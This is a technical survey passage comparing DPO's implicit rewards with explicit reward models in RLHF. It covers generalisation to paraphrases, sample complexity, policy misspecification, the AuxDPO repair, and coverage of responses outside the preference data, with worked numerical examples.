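A more recent result favours explicit reward models. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO picked the better of two responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 64.7% for an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70.0% for the best of the listed 8-billion-parameter models. The DPO model picked the best of several responses 31.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% and 49.2% for the same two explicit models. In the pairwise test, the DPO model was only a few points better than guessing in every category, from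 chat to safety.

A DPO model's score also depends on having the right reference model. *RewardBench* tests ten DPO models with and without their reference models, and accuracy was clearly lower without them. Some developers do not document which reference model they used, and an evaluator who guesses wrong would measure a poor implicit reward even if the policy were excellent.

The controlled studies only cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gap shrinks, grows or reverses in the much larger models that companies deploy.

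### How one training step changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how a single training step on the pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the algebra simple, they hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only its final layer.

Let $h(x,y)$ be the vector that represents the prompt and the whole response inside the network. An explicit reward model multiplies this vector by a set of trained weights. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the reward of the other response by

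$$\eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way. The factor $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ is always positive, and is larger when the model has the pair in the wrong order. The other response gains reward if its representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Its words matter only through the representation. Since representations tend to capture meaning, a response can gain from training even if it shares no words with anything in the data.

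The implicit reward comes from probabilities, which the final layer computes one token at a time. That layer has a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. For small $\eta$, one step changes the implicit reward by

$$\eta\, g\, \beta^2 \big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big], \qquad S(y) = \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}\, \big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, h(x,y_{<l})\big\rangle.$$

The sum runs over every pairing of a token $\bar y_k$ in the other response with a token $y_l$ in the training response, and $\bar y_{<k}$ means the tokens before $\bar y_k$. The inner product again measures similarity, this time between the contexts in which the two tokens occur. But each term also has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

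$$\rho_{kl} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x,y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v \mid x,y_{<l}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens and often negative for different ones, especially those that would each have been likely in the other's place, such as near-synonyms. Raising the probability of one near-synonym can therefore lower the implicit reward of the other.

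In an invented example, a model must answer a question with one word and is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". The last three columns show the change in each word's implicit reward, as multiples of a common positive factor.

| Word | Starting probability | Effect of raising "yes" | Effect of lowering "no" | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
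| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Raising "yes" lowers "sure" more than it lowers either of the negative words. Lowering "no" then raises "sure" by part of what it lost, and "sure" and "never" end up falling by exactly the same amount, so the model has learned nothing about which is better. An explicit reward model could have learned this from the same pair if its representation of "sure" was closer to "yes" than to "no".

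Theorem 2 in Razin and colleagues' paper generalises this tie to any training set that contains only single-token responses and that both kinds of reward can fit perfectly, again with fixed representations. After any amount of training by gradient descent, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of single-token responses that never appeared in training, because training never changes the weights of a token that is absent from the data. Two such tokens keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, so their implicit rewards stay tied.

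The explicit reward model also fits the training data, and after enough training it correctly ranks every new pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. The max-margin separator is the linear rule that divides preferred from rejected training responses with the widest gap. Its accuracy on new responses depends on the representations. If they do not reflect the quality that raters care about, the theorem gives no guarantee that the explicit reward model will generalise well.

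The theorem is about unseen responses, not unseen prompts. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li had already proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

### What the tie does to the policy

The one-word example also lets us directly compare reward accuracy with regret. Suppose "yes" and "sure" are equally good, "no" and "never" are equally bad, and 80% of raters prefer either good word to either bad one. With $\beta = 1$, we train on "yes" against "no" until the implicit margin matches the true one.

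The implicit reward still does not distinguish "sure" from "never". Yet the policy now gives one of the two good words 85% of the time, up from 70% before training, compared with 90% for the optimal policy. Its regret has fallen from 0.16 to 0.07. The policy improves because the words covered in training include a good answer. It produces "sure" less often than it should, but this adds little regret because "yes" is an equally good answer.

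So low accuracy on paraphrases doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy, at least where the data include a good way of answering. The policy would be worse if the only good response used words that weren't in the data.

### A test with four ways of saying yes

Real responses have many tokens, and real training also changes the representations. Razin and colleagues first tested their account on prompts from a collection called Persona, which ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small models to prefer the agreeing responses on 80 prompts, updating every parameter.

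Both kinds of reward were perfectly accurate on the original responses, even with new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement, the explicit reward models remained perfectly accurate, but the implicit rewards were correct about 2% of the time.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, whereas the theorem predicts only a tie. The formula allows for this, since a response with the right meaning can lose reward when its tokens differ from those of the preferred responses. The particular wordings may also have contributed. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four original responses that disagree, so training would have lowered the probability of starting an answer that way. That would still be a failure caused by surface wording, which is the researchers' point,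 but the accuracy might have been nearer to 50% with different paraphrases.

Experiments on UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B ruled out two simpler explanations for why the implicit reward generalises worse. The first is that it depends on the network's representations of unfinished responses, while a standard explicit reward model uses only the representation of the finished one. But an explicit reward model that averaged over all the intermediate representations behaved much like the standard one. The second is that the implicit reward includes a reference model, but removing it made little difference to the pattern.

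A third type of reward model also supports their account. Its score for a response is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. This score is a token probability, but the token is part of the verdict, not the response. Trained on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, such models scored 71.4% on held-out pairs, 66.6% on reworded pairs and 61.6% on maths and code. They were close to the explicit reward models on reworded pairs and on maths and code, and well above the implicit reward on held-out and reworded pairs.

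### Does the policy have more to learn?

Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation, concerning the amount of data. An explicit reward model scores finished responses. A language model generates one token at a time, so to represent the same reward it must also estimate how promising each unfinished response is.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each next token by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the final token, $q^*$ is the true reward of the finished response. For an earlier token it is

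$$q^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(q^*(s \mid y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token that the reference model might write. This is a kind of average over the possible continuations, weighted towards the good ones. In reinforcement learning, such a measure of future prospects is called a value function.

Suppose a response has a reward of 2 if it ends well and 0 if it does not, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model ends well half the time after the opening token A and a tenth of the time after B. The values of $q^*$ are 1.43 and 0.49, so the optimal policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about 2.6, even though the reward does not depend on the opening. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy that changes with the reference model.

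Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data. They construct a task with two-token responses, in which the first token has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the reward directly. With $n$ preference pairs, their Theorem 10 compares the mean squared error in the reward differences:

$$\text{explicit: at most of order } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{implicit: at least of order } \frac{d}{n}.$$

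The reward depends on only a few features. This makes the explicit reward model easier to learn but doesn't help the policy, because the first token's value also includes the reward still available from the second token, and so depends on all $d$ features.

The proof relies on a special set-up in which both methods are given the rule for scoring the second token. The reference model's choice of second token does not depend on the first, and every response in the data is one token repeated. The data must also vary enough to distinguish all $d$ features. If both models instead score the whole response with one set of linear features, as much of the earlier theory assumes, they need the same amount of data.

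The most important assumption is that the explicit reward model is trained with a penalty that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Without this penalty, the upper bound Shi and colleagues quote for its error under maximum likelihood is of order $d/n$, the same as DPO's lower bound. The proven advantage thus comes from combining a simple reward with a training method designed to find simple rewards. Razin and colleagues similarly object that the result depends on a nonstandard model and a method tailored to one particular reward.

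The theorem also stops separating the two methods once there is enough data, because $d/n$ falls faster than $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. Suppose $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and all the unknown constants are 1. With 5,000 pairs, the explicit reward model's error is at most 0.12 and DPO's is at least 0.20, so DPO is worse. With 100,000 pairs, the explicit model's error is at most 0.026 and DPO's is at least 0.010, so either method could have the smaller error.

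Theorem 11 extends the comparison to regret. It also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward and that the reference model chooses the first token uniformly. RLHF's regret is at most of order $(k \log d/n)^{1/4}$, and DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, each multiplied by a factor that depends on how the data vary. With the same numbers and those factors also set to 1, the two bounds cross at about 2,400 pairs. The fourth-root bound probably overstates RLHF's regret, since the proof bounds regret in proportion to the reward error rather than its square. A tighter proof might show a gap over a wider range of sample sizes.

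Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to train both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. With both sets of labels, the explicit reward model increasingly outperformed the implicit one as the training set shrank. This is consistent with the large gap that Razin and colleagues found on familiar data after training on 2,000 pairs. The experiment does not show which mechanism was responsible, because reliance on particular tokens would also do more harm when the data contain fewer wordings.

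### Other explanations and a proposed repair

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML abstract, proposes three causes. The first is that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues dispute this with an experiment in which implicit rewards recognised solutions that their policies never wrote. The second is that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO loss, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' view that the policy has a more complicated function to learn. The third is that vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare, which makes learning through token probabilities inefficient. This is close to the token-level account, since training seldom adjusts a rare token's weights in a useful direction.

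The proposed fix is to compute the reward without the softmax, the step that turns the network's raw token scores into probabilities. According to the abstract, this makes the implicit reward more effective. In the one-word example, "sure" would no longer lose reward whenever "yes" gained, because the rewards would no longer depend on probabilities that must sum to one. "Sure" and "never" would still tie, since training would still leave the weights of both unchanged.

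The repair removes the softmax, so the language model is no longer automatically the optimal policy for its own score. A developer could use the improved score to judge responses or train another model, but its accuracy would be even less informative about the policy that DPO produced.

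## Does DPO find the best available policy when the model cannot represent the true reward?

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes an unrestricted policy, but a real language model may be unable to represent the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this misspecification. DPO then learns a different policy, which isn't always the best one the model can represent, even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

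### Why a language model may be too restricted

In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan contrasts real language models with an ideal tabular model, which could change the probability of any response to any prompt without affecting the others. A model with 7 or 13 billion weights can't do this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a reward function has to score them all. The implicit reward can therefore express only a tiny fraction of all conceivable reward functions.

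The count makes an exact match unlikely, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch is. People's preferences presumably have a lot of structure, and language models represent many structured functions well.

A bigger model would not fix every kind of mismatch. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on the model from preferences that no reward can represent. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds add up, so 94% must prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no reward fits all three figures, even though the majority ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that extra capacity can remove the excess loss caused by a limited model, but not the excess loss caused by preferences that no reward fits, which also affects explicit reward models.

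### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Aditya Gopalan and two co-authors, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and restricts only the policy. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the model can produce with some setting of its parameters, and let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$. Proposition 1 states that, with the true choice probabilities in the loss, DPO's implicit reward is

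$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \underset{r \in \mathcal{R}}{\arg\min} \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y')\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big),$$

where the divergence is between two predictions of which response a rater will choose. (The sum also runs over prompts.) In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express.

If the model can represent the true reward, that reward makes every term zero, so it is a minimum whatever the weights $n_{y,y'}$. If the model cannot represent it, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and the most frequently compared pairs count most. Regret, however, depends on errors in the responses that the policy writes, which may be unrelated to the comparison counts.

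### Three responses and one parameter

Proposition 3 shows how bad the outcome can be. Its example has one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its policy is proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. Training starts from $\theta = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely.

The implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a shared constant. A positive $\theta$ ranks the responses 1, 3, 2, and a negative $\theta$ ranks them 2, 3, 1. No value of $\theta$ can produce the true order, which is 2, 1, 3.

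Suppose $\beta = 10$ and the data compare only responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets $10\theta = 1$ and fits the pair exactly.

| Policy | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 0.033 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 | 0.098 |
| Best available policy | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 2.018 | 0.025 |
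| Optimal policy, no restriction | – | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 2.067 | 0 |

The implicit reward ranks the recorded pair correctly and with exactly the right margin, but the best response has lost probability and regret has tripled.

Response 2 never appears in these data, but the proposition also allows comparisons of all three pairs, provided that comparisons of 1 and 3 dominate. If the other two pairs are equally common, the loss implies that DPO moves in the wrong direction once the data compare 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, which is roughly 65% of all comparisons. With a more even mix, DPO moves in the right direction. More data in the same proportions would not move the minimum of the loss, and a better optimiser would only find it more precisely.

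The drop in average reward looks small because a $\beta$ of 10 keeps every policy near the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the single-pair data give $\theta = 10$. The policy then writes response 1 more than 99.9% of the time and earns an average reward of about 2. The same one-parameter model could have reached almost 3.

If an explicit reward model has learned the true rewards, RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way. The penalty is zero at the reference model, so a different policy can only be optimal if it raises the average reward by at least as much as its penalty. But if the explicit reward model could output only scores of the form $(c, -c, 0)$, it would learn the same wrong reward from the same data, and reinforcement learning would produce the same policy as DPO.

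Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, had earlier traced the difference between reinforcement learning and DPO to the direction of the KL divergence each minimises. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which heavily penalises responses that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would almost never write. DPO, in their analysis, minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalises neglecting responses that $\pi^*$ would write. An unrestricted model reaches $\pi^*$ either way, but a restricted one trained in DPO's direction tends to spread its probability over everything $\pi^*$ covers and over poor responses that lie between the good ones.

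That distinction doesn't explain the three-response example, where minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ gives $\theta = -0.052$, almost the same as the best available value. DPO goes wrong there because the comparisons are so unevenly distributed, a factor that Ji and colleagues leave out of their account.

### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

Shi and colleagues consider the combinations of adequate and inadequate models. They assume unlimited data, exact optimisation and training responses sampled from the reference model, and they judge each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward. In the table, the explicit reward model is adequate if it can represent the true reward, and the policy model is adequate if it can represent $\pi^*$.

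| Explicit reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Both methods reach the optimal policy (Proposition 1) |
| Adequate | Inadequate | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse (3), even with online data (4) |
| Inadequate | Adequate | DPO reaches the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse (5) |
| Inadequate | Inadequate, same limits | The methods produce equally good policies (6); online DPO can beat both (7) |
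| Inadequate | Inadequate, different limits | Either method can win (8 and 9) |

In a small example that covers most of these cases, three responses have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reference model scores 0.667 on the objective, and the optimal policy scores 0.959.

Suppose first that the limitation is in the policy, which has the same one-parameter form $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$ as before. It can make the bad response rarer only by favouring one good response over the other. Doing so raises DPO's loss, because the two good responses are tied in the data and one of them would become less likely than the bad one. The loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, so DPO stays at the reference model, which scores 0.667. RLHF, using the true reward, gives nearly all the probability to one good response and scores 0.890. It can do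 this because the objective doesn't require equally good responses to be equally likely. With a stronger penalty, where $\beta$ is above about a third of the reward gap, RLHF also does best by staying at the reference model.

Fresh data do not necessarily help DPO here. Shi and colleagues compute the gradients numerically in a version with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. They find that online DPO converges to the same poor policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme they chose to bring its loss closer to the true objective.

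If the restriction instead applies to the explicit reward model, so that its score for the bad response must lie halfway between its scores for the good ones, its best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then has no differences in reward to optimise and returns the reference model, at 0.667, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, finds the optimal policy, at 0.959.

It is hard to say which case is closer to practice. Developers have used reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues cite a project whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose policy had 175 billion. But they argue that when the two are the same size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be inadequate, because it has a more complicated function to learn.

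When the reward model and the policy model are inadequate in different ways, a wrong reward can produce the better policy. In one construction for Proposition 8, the true rewards and the policy's restriction are as above, but the explicit reward model can output only the scores 0.1, −0.1 and 0. It therefore ranks one of the good responses below the bad one. DPO's implicit reward gives all three responses the same score. Both rewards are 50% accurate on the two pairs that differ in quality, because the explicit reward gets one pair right and one wrong, while the implicit reward ties both. Yet RLHF's policy scores 0.729 and DPO's scores 0.667.

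Gopalan and colleagues object that Shi and colleagues' example of a weak policy depends on a perfectly symmetrical reward, and that DPO only leaves the starting model unchanged in that example. In their own example, DPO makes the policy worse than the starting model. Both examples prove that these outcomes are possible but don't establish how common they are.

### An earlier comparison of error bounds

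Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already found an advantage for DPO when the explicit reward model is inadequate. They assume rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, apart from the normalising constant. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error of a good linear approximation to the true reward. With $n$ preference pairs, and leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how varied the data are, their limits on the loss of average reward include the terms

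$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\epsilon, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \min\big\{2\epsilon,\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big\},$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the policy in the restricted class that best fits $\pi^*$. Each limit has a further term for the reward given up to stay near the reference model.

More data does not remove RLHF's $2\epsilon$, because the second stage inherits the reward model's errors. DPO's corresponding term shrinks if the developer lowers $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows. But $\beta$ can't fall much faster than that, since it also appears in the denominator of $d_P/(\beta n)$. If the reward and policy have the same number of features and all the constants are 1, the statistical terms are equal at $n = d/\beta^2$. With 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$, they are equal at 100,000 pairs, and RLHF has the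 smaller term when there are fewer pairs.

The result is weaker evidence about misspecified policies than it looks, because Nika and colleagues assume in this part of the paper that the policy class contains the optimal regularised policy. Under that assumption, $\pi_{\theta^*}$ equals $\pi^*$ and DPO's extra term is zero. Read strictly, the bound therefore covers the case in which only the explicit reward model is inadequate, where it agrees with Shi and colleagues' Proposition 5. The bound also measures average reward without the KL penalty, although both methods are designed to maximise the penalised objective. Shi and colleagues use the penalised objective for that reason.

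### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues also tested three of their cases on GPT-2 Large, with three random seeds each. They used an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward, and compared RLHF with online DPO on prompts from a safety dataset. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the explicit reward model by training only its scoring layer and last block.

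RLHF did better with the true reward and a weakened policy. Online DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a fully trained policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, and the proposed explanation is that the particular reward model was too weak.

These results match the theory but test it only loosely. Freezing layers makes a model less flexible, but knowing which layers were trained doesn't establish whether the model can represent the optimal policy. In the test with a weakened policy, RLHF used the true reward instead of learning one from preferences. In the other two tests, online DPO needed labels for the new responses it generated, and those labels presumably came from the true reward, whereas the weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset. Some of online DPO's advantage may therefore have come from better data. GPT-2 Large is also tiny by current standards.

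### AuxDPO, a proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose a change to the DPO loss that is meant to bring a restricted model to the policy RLHF would choose. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each training response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) + \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big).$$

These auxiliary variables let the loss account for parts of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint they could account for all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

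$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the policy's average $\delta$ changes as its parameters start to move away from the reference model's. If it is zero, a small step in any direction leaves the average $\delta$ unchanged to first order.

The constraint comes from approximating RLHF for policies close to the reference model. For these policies, the expected reward is roughly linear in the parameters and the penalty is roughly quadratic, so the best policy depends on the reward only through the gradient of the expected reward. Adding a $\delta$ that meets the constraint doesn't change this gradient, so it doesn't change the policy that RLHF would produce.

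In the three-response example, the constraint requires $\delta$ to be equal for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards split up as

$$(2, 3, 1) = (-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0) + (2.5,\; 2.5,\; 1).$$

The model can express the first part with $\beta\theta = -0.5$, and $\delta$ accounts for the second. The true rewards of responses 1 and 3 differ by 1, which is now the sum of 1.5 from $\delta$ and −0.5 from the policy, so the policy no longer has to favour response 1 to fit the pair. The method still needs some comparisons involving response 2, because otherwise the data contain no information about how good it is.

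Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with two sets of comparison counts. They used the equivalent rewards 1, 2 and 0, each 1 lower than the rewards here, so the average rewards below are 1 higher than the published ones. The reference model's average reward is 2.

| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Method | θ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 1.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.199 |
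| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 |

AuxDPO gives the same policy for both sets of counts, as intended, but it isn't the best one available. The values of $\theta$ correspond to a $\beta$ of 1, where exactly maximising the KL-regularised objective gives a $\theta$ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 2.42. AuxDPO moves $\theta$ only half as far because its constraint relies on the approximation near the reference model.

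The formal guarantee, Proposition 9, therefore holds only for a sufficiently large $\beta$. In this example, the approximation is good at $\beta = 10$, where it gives −0.050 and the exact optimum is −0.053. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives −5 and the exact optimum is about −20, although both policies would write the best response more than 99% of the time. DPO's failure in the example doesn't depend on the approximation, because the implicit rewards are exactly $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0 up to a constant.

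### AuxDPO on language models

The main test used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 difficult questions with ten possible answers each. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either UltraFeedback, which has little to do with such questions, or 80% of MMLU-Pro. The table gives the percentage of questions each trained model answered correctly in its own output.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
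|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was larger on the unfamiliar task. DPO training on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects with listed results, including law (from 27.3% to 23.6%) and history (from 38.1% to 32.6%), while AuxDPO raised accuracy in all ten.

They also measured ranking accuracy on MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2 for this model and two smaller ones. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons. The most striking result was for Qwen3 0.6B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2. Relative to the untrained model, its accuracy fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO.

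In a further experiment, they trained only some of each model's layers, or only a small set of added weights. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was particularly clear in the most restricted settings, as one would expect if AuxDPO corrects for a lack of capacity.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with AuxDPO took about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO. The two main sets of results also don't include a policy trained by RLHF, the most relevant comparison, so they don't show whether AuxDPO gets close to the policy it is meant to reproduce.

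It isn't clear that misspecification explains the gains, either. Many values of $\delta$ satisfy the constraint when responses outnumber parameters, as they do if one counts every possible response. But the implementation assigns a $\delta$ only to the training responses, and a large model has far more parameters than training responses. The gradients of those responses' log-probabilities are then likely to be linearly independent, in which case only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly. In the version for large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and add a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. Proposition 9 doesn't cover that version, which may help for another reason. For instance, $\delta$ may absorb part of each margin and so weaken the push towards extreme margins that one-sided labels create.

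### How restricted are large models in practice?

The same counting argument applies to DPO. If the gradients for the training responses are linearly independent, small parameter changes can produce any pattern of small implicit rewards on those responses. Unlike in the three-response example, the model can then fit one recorded pair without fitting another less well. Its limits would mainly affect responses outside the data, whose probabilities shift as a side effect of fitting the training responses.

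Researchers may disagree about how serious misspecification is because they consider different sets of responses. Yang and colleagues expect the gap between what a large network can express and what it should express to be small. They assume this instead of measuring it, and they define the gap only over pairs in the dataset, where it may well be small. Gopalan and colleagues consider the reward of every possible response, which no finite model is flexible enough to represent.

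Some indirect evidence suggests that real models are far from tabular. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged the raw token scores of a wide range of modern models in large tables, by prompt and response, and found that a small number of underlying patterns accounts for most of each table. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. A model with so much shared structure can't easily change its behaviour on one prompt alone. But the true reward may have a similar structure, in which case the restriction would cause little regret. None of these studies measures how far the preferences of real raters lie outside what a large model can express, so the size of the resulting regret is unknown.

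## What does the policy do with responses that the preference data never covered?

A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the responses that a language model could write. DPO training still changes the probabilities of all the others, because responses share the model's parameters and the probabilities must sum to one. The loss does not determine which of those other responses become more likely.

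### Why the loss leaves this open

The DPO loss depends only on differences in implicit reward between compared responses. Halving the probability of every compared response to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to any response outside the data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) uses linear algebra to describe the problem. It represents each comparison as a vector with 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for everything else, and stacks these vectors into a matrix $Q$. The loss depends on the policy only through $Q(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Because $Q$ has one row per comparison and one column per possible response, it has far more columns than rows, so a huge number of policies give the same loss.

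In the paper's smallest example, two raters compare the same two responses and disagree, and nobody judges a third. If the reference model finds the first two equally likely, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the loss, but so does (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). Lowering the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor never changes the loss, so such ties between policies don't require conflicting labels, though the paper suggests they might. Conflicting labels matter only because without them the loss has no minimum at finite probability ratios.

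RLHF's KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so it guards against drift by rising when the policy moves towards text that is unlikely under the reference model. DPO's loss contains no such average, and its $\beta$ only scales the margins between compared responses.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem about coverage. Their global condition requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

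$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy under consideration. If those policies include ones that always write the same response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{500}$.

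The local condition requires the same kind of bound, with a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that if a reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on responses sampled from the reference model, DPO's regret is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\,\varepsilon$ and RLHF's is at most of order $C_{\text{loc}}\,\varepsilon$. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee when the global condition fails.

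One counterexample has three responses, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. The policy's implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by the same small amount, so the probabilities of these two responses sum to less than one, and the third response gets the rest. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is therefore infinite, and its objective is minus infinity.

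A real language model gives every response some probability, which makes the problem finite but doesn't remove it. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the reference model writes each of the first two responses half the time. Both have a true reward of 0. The third has a true reward of −5 and a reference probability of $e^{-200}$, which is typical of a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.14. If the first two responses each have an implicit reward of −0.01, the policy writes the third 9.5% of the time. The reward's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is only 0.01, and the margin between the first two is exactly right. But the third response has an implicit reward of 19.8, and the regret is 2.3.

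RLHF avoids this outcome if the explicit reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. Developers commonly clip or normalise scores, so this assumption is realistic. The reference model scores at least $-R$ and incurs no penalty, while no policy can score more than $R$. The optimal policy's penalty is therefore at most $2R$, so its divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. The closed-form solution also implies that no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$. With $R = 5$ in the example, the third response's probability would be at most $e^{-100}$.

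The separation depends on that bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail on the same counterexample if the explicit reward model gave the third response an arbitrarily high score. The local constant can also be very large, because a policy with a modest divergence may still make a few responses far more likely.

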